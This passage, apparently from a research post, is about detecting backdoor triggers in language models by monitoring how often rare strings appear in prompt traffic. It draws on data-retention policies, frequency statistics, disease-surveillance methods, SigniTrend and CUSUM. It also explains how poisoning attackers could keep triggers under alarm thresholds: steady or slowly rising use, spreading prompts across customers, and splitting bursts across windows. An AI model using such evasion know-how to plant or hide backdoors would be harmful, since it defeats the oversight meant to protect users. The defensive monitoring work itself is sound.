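| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Usually up to 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged |
| Gemini API | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts, if automated checks find suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
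| Google Cloud, other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI" | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

The 90-day logs for ordinary Google models are kept the longest but would be the least useful for counting. A prompt with an unknown trigger can look harmless, so automated checks may never select it. A log of only suspicious prompts also can't be used to measure how often a string normally appears.

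Google Cloud's terms for a restricted version of the Gemini 4 Argon model permit something closer to counting rare strings. They allow automated software to make "anonymized shingles" from prompts and responses and to analyse usage patterns. Shingles are usually short, overlapping sequences of words or characters, so this may resemble counting hashed sequences. Google Cloud doesn't explain how it makes the shingles or what patterns it looks for.

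Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or responses after answering a request. OpenAI offers these agreements to approved customers and leaves their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. Anthropic has similar agreements but keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A provider could in principle count strings while processing each request and store only keyed hashes, but customers might reasonably object that a hash of their text is still retained data.

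In 2026 both companies decided that some dangers require them to look for patterns across requests. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had zero retention. One reason it gives is that attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past a model's safeguards. Someone repeating an unreliable backdoor trigger would produce a similar pattern of requests, although Anthropic doesn't mention backdoors.

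Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later announced a less intrusive option, which stores the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic plans to introduce it gradually from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Alerts will go to the customer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so the customer's own security team will have to investigate them.

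OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays either in storage the customer controls or encrypted under the customer's key. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

Storing each customer's text separately could make a trigger harder to count. If forty customers each had one prompt containing it, every store would have a count of one and none would show a spike. To add the counts together, the stores would have to share keyed hashes made with the same key, not just the category and severity of an alert.

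Deletion after 30 days also limits how far back an investigator can look. Swanda and colleagues test new detection rules on stored prompts, and an operator could search the same kind of archive to find when a suspicious string first appeared. If an attacker sent one planted conversation a day for 100 days, a 30-day archive would contain only the last 30. But Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, for five years, so an attacker who rated all 100 conversations would leave a much longer record.

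## What baseline statistics are needed?

A baseline has to record how a string's daily count varies, as well as its average. If one customer sends a string in sixty prompts on the day each month when it issues invoices, and nobody sends it otherwise, the string averages two prompts a day. A count of forty is far above that average but would be low for an invoice day.

No operator appears to have published a baseline for rare tokens in LLM traffic. The best evidence about what a baseline would need comes from word counts on Twitter, statistical theory and disease surveillance, where health authorities have monitored thousands of mostly small counts for decades.

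### The figures to keep

| Figure for each string | Example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 2 in every 10 million prompts | To work out the count to expect in a window |
| Variance | 10, for daily counts | To judge how far ordinary counts stray from the mean |
| Number of distinct accounts | 2 a day | To distinguish wide use from one busy account |
| First-seen date | 3 March | To check whether the string appeared before or after a model's release |
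| Daily and weekly pattern | Half as many at weekends | To avoid an alarm every Monday |

The variance is the average squared difference between each day's count and the mean. It is zero for a string that appears in exactly two prompts every day, and 116 for the invoice string in a 30-day month.

The operator needs the total volume of the whole stream, because a string's count should double if the number of prompts doubles. It also needs the mix of languages, customers and tasks, since each has its own vocabulary. Finally, it needs the rate at which new strings appear. A sudden jump in that rate usually means that the traffic has changed, perhaps because a large customer has joined or a software update has started splitting text differently.

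A string that appears twice a month is too rare to show a weekly pattern. The operator can estimate one from overall traffic, or from the traffic of customers who use the string. If those customers send half as many prompts on Saturdays as on weekdays, the string's expected Saturday count is half its expected weekday count.

First-seen dates are hard to store because the software has to recognise every string it has ever counted, including billions that appeared only once. A Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item is in a set, could do this without storing the strings. It would never label an old string as new, but with about ten bits per string, it would label roughly 1% of new strings as old. A separate filter for each month would give an approximate first-seen date.

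### Why most strings are rare

Word frequencies in ordinary language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The thousandth most common word, for example, appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. A few words therefore make up much of any text, and most of the vocabulary rarely appears.

Weiler (2016), in *Event Detection in High Throughput Social Media*, counted 127,976,527 words in a typical week of English tweets, 6,452,098 of them distinct. Of the distinct words, 4,978,292 (77%) appeared only once. The mean frequency was 19.8 and the median was 1, so an average over all words would describe hardly any of them.

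Under Zipf's law, about half the words in a vocabulary should appear just once. If the word of rank k appears C/k times, every word up to rank C should appear at least once, but only those up to rank C/2 should appear at least twice. The share of one-off words on Twitter was higher, and Weiler points to the many misspellings, abbreviations and user names.

Prompts probably have an even longer tail, because customers paste in codes and log fragments, and counting short sequences lengthens it further. Most of the distinct strings an operator sees will probably have almost no history.

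### How many strings will be new?

One simple way to look for triggers would be to raise an alarm whenever a string appears for the first time. The Good-Turing estimate of how often that would happen is the number of strings seen exactly once divided by the total number of string occurrences (*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, 2012).

Suppose a log contains 10 million string occurrences, and 200,000 strings appear in it exactly once. The estimated probability that the next occurrence is of a string not in the log is 200,000 / 10,000,000, or 2%, so about 2,000 of the next 100,000 occurrences will be of such strings.

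This works because an occurrence removed at random from the log is like a new arrival compared with the remaining 9,999,999 entries. Its string will be missing from those entries only if it appeared exactly once in the full log, which has a 2% chance. A real new arrival is compared with all 10 million entries, but the one extra entry makes almost no difference.

The estimate is very accurate if occurrences are independent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most 0.6179/n for a log of n occurrences, whatever the distribution of frequencies. With 10 million occurrences, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.025 percentage points. The true unseen share is also rarely far from its average. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, in a log of this size, the chance of it being at least 0.1 percentage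 points above its average is at most 1 in 22,000.

Real prompts aren't independent, because someone who types a new product name will often type it again a minute later. The name then no longer counts as a string seen once, even though only one person has typed it, so the estimate tends to be too low. Counting each string once per account removes much of this error.

Weiler's figures give an estimate of 4,978,292 / 127,976,527, or about 3.9%. At that rate, roughly 700,000 of the next day's 18 million words would never have appeared before. A trigger such as `<SUDO>` would be one of them on its first appearance, and its newness would not distinguish it from the misspellings and user names. Newness alone is therefore a weak signal. It is more useful combined with other figures, for example if a string that first appeared yesterday has now come from forty accounts.

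### Random variation and bursts

The simplest model of a string's counts assumes that prompts containing it arrive independently and at a steady average rate. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution. If the mean is m, the probability of a count of exactly k is:

m^k × e^(−m) / k!

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the operator only needs to estimate the mean. If a string appears in an average of two prompts a day, this distribution gives a 13.5% chance that no prompts contain it on a given day. The chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 21,500, or one day in 59 years.

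Real counts usually vary more than this, a pattern statisticians call overdispersion, because related prompts arrive in groups with quiet periods in between. A worker may paste the same part number into several conversations, a team may share a file, or a news story may lead hundreds of people to ask a chatbot about the same unfamiliar name.

The negative binomial distribution allows for such bursts by letting the underlying rate change from day to day. If the rate follows a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities) with mean m and variance m²/r, the variance of the counts is:

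m + m²/r

The m term comes from the chance arrival of individual prompts, and the m²/r term comes from changes in the rate. A small r means large bursts, while a very large r gives almost the same results as the Poisson model.

For example, a string with a mean of two and an r of 0.5 has a variance of 2 + 4/0.5, or 10. It would appear in ten or more prompts on about 3.7% of days, or one day in 27. An operator who used the Poisson model for this string would expect such a day less than twice a century.

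Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested the same type of seasonal regression with a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution on simulated disease counts. They set both versions to raise false alarms in 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak, but the Poisson version raised them in 3.3% of those weeks and the negative binomial version in 0.7%.

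The Poisson version also detected more outbreaks, 67.8% against 44.8%, because it raised alarms more readily whether or not there was an outbreak. The test somewhat favoured the negative binomial version, because the test counts were generated from that distribution. Even so, an operator who assumes Poisson variation will get far more alarms than planned if its counts come in bursts.

### Borrowing history from similar strings

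A rare string has too little history to show how bursty it is. Suppose a string has appeared five times in 100 days, a mean of 0.05 a day. If the five appearances fell on different days, the variance is about the same as the mean, as in the Poisson model. If they all fell on one day, the variance is about five times the mean. In that case, the string could be naturally bursty, or one person could have pasted it five times that day and never needed it again.

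Pooling similar strings can help. The operator estimates one r for the whole group and a separate mean for each string. With 10,000 strings that have each appeared five times, the software can use 50,000 appearances to estimate how often they cluster. A sensible group might combine strings from the same part of the input that are similar in frequency and type, such as names, error codes or random-looking text. If the monitor stores only keyed hashes, the software has to record each string's type before hashing it.

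Estimating a string's mean also requires data from its group. If a string appears once today, for the first time, and its history starts today, its average is one a day, which is almost certainly too high. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, faced the same problem with newly identified organisms. They started each organism's record at its first report, because laboratories might not have been looking for it earlier, and subtracted one from that first count to reduce the bias.

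An operator could instead combine the string's own record with the group's average. If similar strings appear about once every ten days, the software can treat every string as though it began with one appearance in ten days. The estimated rate is then:

(1 + appearances) / (10 + days of history)

If a string appears three times in 20 days, the estimate is 4/30, or 0.13 a day, slightly below the raw average of 0.15. A string that doesn't appear in 20 days gets 1/30 rather than zero. The group has less influence as a string's history grows.

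Pooling gave encouraging results in a test on detecting unusual rises in sick leave across many companies. The method in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) estimates one r for all the companies and a separate normal level for each. In one simulated scenario with 50 companies, it raised false alarms in about 2.5% of weeks, which was its target, compared with about 17% for a standard method without pooling.

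Both methods detected about half of the medium-sized rises in the main simulations, so pooling reduced false alarms while still catching about as many of these rises. But the simulated companies all had the same degree of burstiness, as the method assumes, and real strings may differ. If the operator pools an invented word with error codes that arrive in large bursts, the group's variance will be too high for the word, and a real rise could look normal.

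### Disease surveillance in England and Wales

Health authorities in England and Wales have used software to check laboratory reports for outbreaks since the early 1990s. Every weekend, the software compares the past week's count for each organism with that organism's history. Epidemiologists receive a ranked list of about 20 unusual rises to investigate. This is the closest long-running parallel to a token-frequency monitor because the software also tracks thousands of counts, most of them very small.

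Enki and colleagues analysed twenty years of this data. Of 3,303 types of organism, half never had more than one report in any week, and 637 appeared in only one week. The most common type averaged 1,480 reports a week. Among the 2,254 types with more than a year of data, 59% varied more than they would under the Poisson model, and 32% had a clear seasonal pattern.

Some of the extra variation arose because certain laboratories sent their results in batches, which made counts by reporting date more uneven than counts by sample date. Customers who run overnight batches of prompts could have the same effect on an operator's counts.

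The software uses one method for every organism:

1. It takes the organism's weekly counts from the previous five years.
2. It fits a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count depends on a starting level, a trend and the time of year.
3. It estimates how much the counts vary, assuming that the variance is a fixed multiple of the expected count.
4. It gives unusually high past weeks less weight and fits the regression again, so that an old outbreak doesn't raise the expected count.
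5. It compares the current count with an upper limit that ordinary variation would rarely exceed.

The regression is called quasi-Poisson because it relaxes the Poisson rule that the variance equals the mean, and instead lets the variance be φ times the mean. An organism with a mean of two and a φ of five has a variance of ten, the same as the negative binomial string with an r of 0.5. If the mean rises to 20, the variance is 100 with φ still at five, but 820 with r still at 0.5. An operator that pools common and rare strings would therefore have to check which rule fits its counts better.

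Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, concluded that the original method raised too many false alarms, mainly because it used too few baseline weeks and reduced the weight of high past counts too much. To allow for the seasons, the original method estimated the mean, trend and variance from only 35 weeks, the seven around the same date in each of the five previous years. The revised method uses the full five years and represents the seasons by dividing each year into ten periods.

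The down-weighting problem is less obvious. The original method reduced the weight of any week whose count was more than about one standard deviation above the expected value. If the adjusted counts followed a normal distribution, about 16% of ordinary weeks would be that high. Because the method down-weighted these weeks as possible outbreaks, it underestimated both the usual level and the usual variation. The revised method reduces a week's weight only above 2.58 standard deviations, which about 0.5% of ordinary weeks would exceed.

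To measure the effect, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) needed realistic data with outbreaks at known times. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, they split each organism's real counts into ordinary cases and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and recombined the two. They then tested the original method and two versions of the revision.

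The original version raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks without an outbreak, and both revised versions did so in less than 0.9%. The share of outbreaks detected fell from 57% to between 51% and 53%. Public Health England, which ran the system at the time, judged the tradeoff worthwhile and adopted the version with a negative binomial upper limit. In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulations, detection fell further, from 56.9% to 43.3%, while false alarms fell from 2.3% to 1.0% of weeks.

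An operator that wants to keep past attacks out of its baseline would do better to reduce the weight of only the most extreme days than to delete every day that looks high. Deleting them all would also remove ordinary busy days, which belong in the baseline.

The comparison is weakest for the very rare strings that matter most in LLM traffic. The methods never flag an organism with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues therefore left out the 1,345 of their 2,304 organisms that had never reached five cases in four weeks, so their results come from the more common ones. Even the revised method sometimes has too little data to fit a trend, according to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*.

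### Separate baselines for customers and languages

Suppose a hospital's software includes a drug code in one of every 1,000 prompts it sends, and nobody else uses that code. If the hospital sends 100 prompts a day during a trial and 10,000 after it introduces the software on every ward, the expected daily count rises from 0.1 to 10. This is a hundredfold increase against a baseline for the whole stream, but no change against a baseline for the hospital's own rate per prompt.

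Languages have the same effect on a larger scale. If an operator launches its chatbot in Finland, the counts of thousands of ordinary Finnish words will rise together from almost zero. Their rates within Finnish prompts should be fairly stable, so the operator can compare new counts with earlier Finnish text, if it has any. For a new language or customer, it may have to wait several weeks before alarms are useful.

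Separate baselines for each customer also leave even less data on a rare string. A string that appears twice a day across 200 customers appears on average once per customer every 100 days. Pooling reduces this problem because the software can estimate a level for each customer while using data from all of them to estimate variation.

The operator should also keep a baseline for the whole stream, because a trigger spread thinly across many customers would noticeably raise only the total. The English and Welsh system has found outbreaks in which each area had only a few extra cases but the national total was clearly unusual. Enki and colleagues list several salmonella outbreaks between 2009 and 2012 as examples.

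### When normal traffic changes

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in what counts as normal. LLM traffic is likely to drift much faster than the rates of most diseases, because customers come and go, people find new uses for chatbots, and new software adds its own standard phrases to prompts. A service that launched a year ago also has too little history for a five-year baseline.

COVID-19 created a similar problem for the disease monitors. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how England's health agency changed its method to follow daily cases in 316 local areas. The agency replaced the five-year baseline with a 42-day one and the seasonal pattern with a day-of-the-week pattern. It still uses the revised five-year method for its routine weekly checks.

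A short baseline adapts quickly but contains less data. A string that averages two appearances a day should appear about 84 times in 42 days, which is enough to estimate its mean with a typical error of about 11% if the appearances are independent. A string that averages one appearance a month would appear only once or twice in that time. An operator could use recent weeks to estimate the volume and mix of traffic, which change quickly, and a longer record to estimate the burstiness of each group of strings, if that changes more slowly.

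Simms and colleagues also found that dividing by total volume can create false alarms. Their first version divided COVID-19 cases by the number of tests, so that more testing alone wouldn't look like more disease. In March 2021, secondary school pupils began regular testing, which added a huge number of mostly negative results. When testing fell again about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and more areas received a red warning, probably because of the change in testing. The team then switched to case counts alone.

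The same could happen if a customer sent five million short automated requests a day for a month and then stopped. If the daily total fell from fifteen million to ten million prompts, every other string's share of the traffic would rise by half, even if its use had not changed. Calculating rates within each customer and task is a better solution than dropping the adjustment for volume, which would cause different errors in a growing service.

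### A trigger already in the baseline

Down-weighting unusually high days removes an attacker's past use of a trigger from the baseline only if that use came in short bursts. If the attacker used the trigger steadily throughout the baseline period, no single day would look unusually high.

A regression that includes a trend could miss a slow increase, because the expected count would rise with the actual count. For example, an attacker who began with two prompts a day and sent 5% more each week would reach forty a day after about 61 weeks.

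A gap between the baseline period and the days being tested can keep a recent attack out of the baseline. Duchemin and colleagues leave out the latest 26 weeks for this reason, and Simms and colleagues left out the latest 14 days. But predictions get worse as the gap grows. In the COVID-19 system, the average prediction error was 39.7 cases a day for predictions one day ahead and 102.8 for predictions 14 days ahead, when cases averaged 216 a day.

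The operator could also save a copy of the baseline before each model's release. If an attacker began testing a trigger after the release, the string would be missing from that copy and would stand out even if its count never rose again. This comparison wouldn't help with conversations planted for a future model's training, or with a trigger that was already on a popular web page.

### Public chat collections

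An operator with no past traffic could start with a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where people could try different models.

Collections of this size are too small to give baselines for individual rare strings. A string that appears in two of every ten million prompts has an expected count of 0.2 in one million prompts, and about an 82% chance of not appearing at all. An operator who didn't find it would learn almost nothing about how rare it was.

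The collections are also mostly people's messages to a free chatbot and its replies, so they lack most of the system prompts, company files and tool outputs that businesses send to a model. Many of the conversations date from 2023, before coding agents became common. An operator's most frequent strings might include a customer's standard instructions, which appear nowhere in public data.

Public conversations are still useful for testing the counting software and for making a first guess at how much the counts for certain types of string vary. The operator should replace those guesses with figures from its own traffic once it has a few weeks of counts.

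## When does a rise count as a spike?

Once the operator has a baseline, it has to choose the count at which the software raises an alarm. There are no known published thresholds for rare strings in LLM traffic, so the operator has to rely on probability theory and on tests of systems that detect sudden rises in news, Twitter posts and gamma rays from space.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and tracks 200,000 rare strings, each of which appears in an average of 0.5 prompts a day. Under the Poisson model, the chance that a given string appears in exactly k prompts on a given day is:

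0.5^k × e^(−0.5) / k!

The chance of exactly five prompts is 0.03125 × 0.6065 / 120, or 0.000158. Adding the chances of six, seven and so on gives 0.00017 for five or more, or about one day in 5,800. The chance of eight or more is 0.00000006, or one day in 16 million.

A threshold of five would raise dozens of false alarms a day, because the monitor makes 200,000 of these comparisons daily. A threshold of eight would very rarely be reached by chance if the Poisson model holds. If the counts came in bursts, with an r of 0.5, an ordinary string would reach eight about one day in 970, and the operator would need a higher threshold.

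Suppose an attacker adds an average of ten prompts a day, with the daily number also following a Poisson distribution. The string's mean rises to 10.5, and the alarm misses the attack only if the count is seven or lower. The probability of that is the sum of 10.5^k × e^(−10.5) / k! for k from 0 to 7, which is 0.18, so the alarm detects the attack 82% of the time. If the attacker adds an average of only three prompts a day, the mean is 3.5, the corresponding sum is 0.97, and the alarm detects the attack about 3% of the time.

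| Prompts the attacker adds, on average | Caught by an alarm at 5 | Caught by an alarm at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These are the chances of detection on a single day. An attacker who sent exactly ten prompts a day would set off the alarm with a threshold of eight every day.

### How SigniTrend scores a rising word

SigniTrend, which Schubert and colleagues published in 2014, compares each word's latest frequency with the word's own history. It stores two numbers per word, a moving average and a moving variance, and updates them at the end of each period:

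1. Δ = new frequency − old average
2. New average = old average + α × Δ
3. New variance = (1 − α) × (old variance + α × Δ²)

The setting α controls how quickly old data loses influence. The operator can derive it from a half-life, the time after which data counts half as much, using α = 1 − 0.5^(1/half-life). A half-life of seven days gives an α of about 0.094.

The simplest score would be the number of standard deviations by which the new frequency exceeds the average. That works badly for rare words. A string that averages 0.5 prompts a day has a standard deviation of 0.71 under the Poisson model, so three prompts would score (3 − 0.5) / 0.71, or 3.5. A score above three sounds exceptional, but any one of these strings would reach it about one day in 70. SigniTrend therefore adds a constant, β:

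score = (new frequency − the larger of the average and β) / (standard deviation + β)

Weiler gives an example from the 2014 World Cup match between Germany and Brazil. The expected number of mentions of the Brazilian player Fernandinho was 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the actual number was 14. The score was 3.1, just above the alarm level of three, but it would have been about 50 without β.

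The choice of β strongly affects how a trigger scores. *SPOTHOT*, a 2016 extension of the system that also tracks locations, suggests a β equivalent to ten posts for Twitter, on the grounds that ten mentions could happen by chance. In the worked example, forty prompts containing a trigger would then score only (40 − 10) / (0.71 + 10), or 2.8. With a β of one prompt, they would score 22.8. A high β suits a system that looks for news, because forty posts are seldom a story. It also allowed for the system receiving only part of Twitter's posts, whereas an operator can count all of its own traffic.

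SigniTrend saves memory by storing its averages and variances in a hashed table much like a count-min sketch, except that a cell shared by two words keeps the more frequent word's figures instead of adding the two together. In an example from Schubert and colleagues, "WhatsApp" has an average of 45, and the pair "Obama" and "US" has an average of 20. They share a cell, which holds 45, but the pair's other cell still holds 20, so taking the smaller number gives the pair's correct average.

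Schubert, Weiler and Kriegel point out in *Scalable Detection of Emerging Topics and Geo-spatial Events in Large Textual Streams* (2016) that the hashed table can overestimate a rare word's average without affecting the score, as long as the estimate stays below β. An operator who lowered β to catch triggers would lose much of that protection against overestimates. But the operator in the worked example wouldn't need a hashed table, because storing both numbers exactly for 200,000 strings takes only 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per number.

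A moving average also makes an attack harder to detect as it continues, because the attack raises the baseline. Suppose β is one prompt, the half-life is seven days, and a string that averages 0.5 prompts a day appears in ten prompts on each of two consecutive days. Its score on the first day is 5.3. The update then raises its average to 1.4 and its standard deviation from 0.71 to 2.86, so its score on the second day is only 2.2. An operator who missed the first alarm might not get another. It would be safer to stop updating a string's baseline after an alarm until someone has investigated.

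Schubert's *Class SigniTrendChangeDetection* documents open-source code that an operator could use to try the score on one string at a time. The operator chooses the half-life, β and the lowest score to report. The code also detects falls, which a frequency monitor would have to ignore.

### How well SigniTrend worked

The tests of SigniTrend mostly measured whether it could find large rises in a huge vocabulary. In the test with artificial words in news articles, Weiler found that it detected the words reliably when the frequency setting, a multiplier, was above 0.05. At 0.05, a word appeared in at most about 1.4% of articles at its peak. The same share of the worked example's traffic would be about 13,500 prompts a day.

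A second test compared the hashed table with exact counts on Twitter data, using only very strong events, with scores of at least 20. A table with 262,144 cells found 99% of the events that exact counting found, but one with 16,384 cells found only 34%. A large enough table therefore loses little information about strong events. The test didn't measure how often the alarms concerned something real, because both methods used the same score.

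No complete list of real events existed to check the results against, so Weiler also examined the highest-scoring results by hand. These included the Boston Marathon bombing and Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Four of the 20 strongest regional events were waves of spam that Schubert and colleagues attribute to one very active spammer in Turkey. One wave involved "otortfv", a meaningless string that scored 223 in central Turkey.

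That result is the closest to a trigger, since one sender repeated a string that hardly anyone else used. But with a β of ten posts, a score of 223 requires more than 2,200 mentions in one period, far more than the ten or forty uses a trigger might get. SigniTrend's tests support tracking every string against its own history, but they don't show that its score can detect so few uses.

### Likelihood ratios for small counts

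Satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts have a similar counting problem. These bursts are brief flashes from distant exploding stars, and a detector sees one as an unusual number of photons (particles of light) in a short time. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, measure how unusual a count is with a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable the count is at the higher rate that fits it best with how probable it is at the normal rate. If the observed count c is above the expected count e, the log-likelihood ratio statistic is:

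LR = 2 × [c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)]

The square root of LR can be read roughly as a number of standard deviations. If the operator expects 0.5 prompts and sees eight, LR is 2 × [8 × ln(16) − 7.5], or 29.4, which corresponds to 5.4 standard deviations. The table compares the scores for a string that averages 0.5 prompts a day.

| Count | Poisson chance of that count or more | Standard deviations above average | SigniTrend score, β of 1 | SigniTrend score, β of 10 | Square root of LR |
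|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.014 | 3.5 | 1.2 | Below 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 6.4 | 2.3 | Below 0 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.00000006 | 10.6 | 4.1 | Below 0 | 5.4 |
| 40 | Practically 0 | 55.9 | 22.8 | 2.8 | 16.5 |

For a single string with a known rate, the likelihood ratio can't detect anything that a Poisson threshold misses, because both always rank a higher count as more unusual. The ratio is more useful for comparing strings with different normal rates. Forty prompts is very unusual for a string that averages 0.5 (a score of 16.5) but unremarkable for one that averages 35 (a score of 0.8).

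Converting to standard deviations is only approximate for such small counts. In a normal distribution, the chance of a value at least 5.4 standard deviations above the mean is about 3 in 100 million, half the true Poisson figure. The operator could instead rank strings by their exact probabilities, since a computer can calculate 200,000 of them very quickly. The operator could also use the negative binomial distribution for these calculations to allow for bursts.

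### Why not compare the whole distribution?

Another approach is to compare all of today's token frequencies with yesterday's and raise an alarm if the overall difference is unusually large. This might detect a new customer or a change in language, but it would rarely detect a trigger, because ten trigger prompts are only 0.001% of the daily traffic in the worked example.

Suppose the operator takes the absolute change in each rare string's count since yesterday and adds up all 200,000 changes. Between two ordinary days, the total would be about 135,000, and chance would typically move it up or down by about 330. Ten trigger prompts would add about ten, which would be indistinguishable from the random variation in the other 199,999 strings. Including common words would add even more variation.

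Donoho and Kipnis (2020) explain in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* that tests for general differences between two distributions have little power when only a few categories change. Comparisons of writing style have the same problem, because only a few words out of thousands may show that two texts have different authors (*Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship*, 2019).

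Donoho and Kipnis report that when normal counts are low and their rates are known, no test is more powerful than looking only at the most surprising category. That result applies in the limit of very large tables, but it supports checking each string separately.

The result also requires known rates, and one earlier day is too little data to estimate them well. If a string appeared in eight prompts today and none yesterday, and the operator had no other history, it could only calculate the chance that all eight prompts would fall on the later of the two days, which is 0.5^8, or one in 256. With a known average of 0.5 prompts a day, the same count has a chance of one in 16 million.

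An operator who checked only the most surprising string could miss an attacker who used hundreds of different triggers a few times each. Higher Criticism, the test that Donoho and Kipnis adapt, checks instead for an excess of moderately surprising counts. On an ordinary day in the worked example, about 2,880 strings would appear in three or more prompts. If 3,200 did, the total would be six standard deviations above the expected number, even if no string appeared in as many as eight prompts. The operator would know that something had changed but not which strings were responsible, and a large new customer could have the same effect.

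### Choosing the window

If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, a window of W prompts will contain Wp trigger prompts on average. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, p is 0.00001. A window of 10,000 prompts would then contain 0.1 trigger prompts on average, and about nine in ten such windows would contain none. A window of 1,000,000 prompts would contain ten on average.

If the attacker uses the trigger steadily, a longer window makes the attack easier to detect. The number of attack prompts grows in proportion to the window length W, but the random variation in the string's ordinary count grows only with the square root of W, so a window four times as long doubles the attack's size relative to that variation. If the attacker sends the prompts in a single burst, a window longer than the burst makes the attack harder to detect, because it adds ordinary prompts but no more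 trigger prompts.

The next table applies this to the worked example. At each threshold, chance alarms are at least as rare as they are with the daily threshold of eight. The attacker's numbers are averages, and each burst falls entirely within one window.

| Window | Alarm at | Ten prompts within one hour | Ten prompts spread over one day | Three prompts a day for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5 | 97% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
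| One day | 8 | 82% | 82% | 17% |
| One week | 17 | 20% | 20% | 95% |

No single window does well in every column. The operator could run all three, but the extra tests would produce more false alarms. Under the Poisson model, an ordinary string's daily chance of an alarm would rise from about 6 in 100 million to about 9 in 100 million.

A 100-day window would expose the attacker who plants one conversation a day for future training. The token would appear about 150 times in that window instead of the usual 50 or so, an increase that random variation would practically never produce. The operator would need to keep only the daily counts for that long, not the prompts.

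Experience with satellites that detect gamma-ray bursts suggests that the choice of windows deserves particular attention. Ward and colleagues describe detectors that test windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more time units at the same time. Newer satellites added many other criteria for triggering an alarm, often without finding more bursts, but testing a wider range of window lengths did help. In its first four years, the burst monitor on the Fermi space telescope recorded 953 bursts. Of these, 135 triggered it over windows that an earlier instrument had not tested, mostly windows longer than that instrument's maximum of 1.024 seconds.

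Counting over long periods can hide a short spike. Weiler grouped counts of Twitter posts about IBM into periods of five minutes, one hour, 12 hours and one day. A short peak that a public benchmark had labelled as an anomaly almost disappeared in the 12-hour and one-day counts.

Fixed windows can also split a burst. If an attacker sends six prompts just before midnight and six just after, neither day's count reaches eight. A sliding window, such as the last 24 hours recalculated every hour, would contain all twelve.

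The software can also check counts more often than it updates the baseline. The Twitter system in *SPOTHOT* checks every minute but updates its averages only every 15 to 60 minutes. Each check includes the previous period's counts, because frequencies based on only the first few minutes of a new period would be very uncertain.

### Adding up small rises

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can detect a small, lasting rise without a fixed window. It keeps a running total for each string, which goes up when the string appears more often than usual and otherwise falls back towards zero. Ward and colleagues give this version for Poisson counts:

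new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + x × ln(μ) − λ × (μ − 1)]

Here, x is the day's count, λ is the normal rate, and μ is how many times higher the operator expects the rate to be during an attack. If λ is 0.5 and the operator wants to catch an attacker who adds three prompts a day, the attack rate would be 3.5 and μ is 7. Each prompt then adds 1.95 to the total, and each day subtracts 3.

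| Day | Prompts containing the string | Change in the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | +4.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 3 | +2.8 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | +4.8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 3 | +2.8 | 18.1 |

This attack would trigger a CUSUM alarm set at 16.6 on the fifth day, although no daily count came near eight. The total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so an ordinary string starting from zero has at most an e^(−16.6) chance of reaching 16.6 before its total returns to zero. False alarms for one string would therefore be at least 16 million days apart on average, about as rare as with the daily alarm at eight. But the daily alarm would take about 37 days on average to detect an attacker adding three prompts a day, compared with about five for CUSUM.

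With these settings, CUSUM is less sensitive to a sudden burst than the daily alarm. Starting from zero, it needs eleven prompts to raise an alarm on the first day. An attacker who added ten prompts on average that day would trigger it 48% of the time, compared with 82% for the daily alarm. The operator would do better to use both.

Ward and colleagues prove that, for any fixed window, some choice of μ makes CUSUM detect everything the window detects, and possibly more. The proof uses the same likelihood threshold for both methods. CUSUM effectively checks more possible starting times, so it would also raise more false alarms at that threshold.

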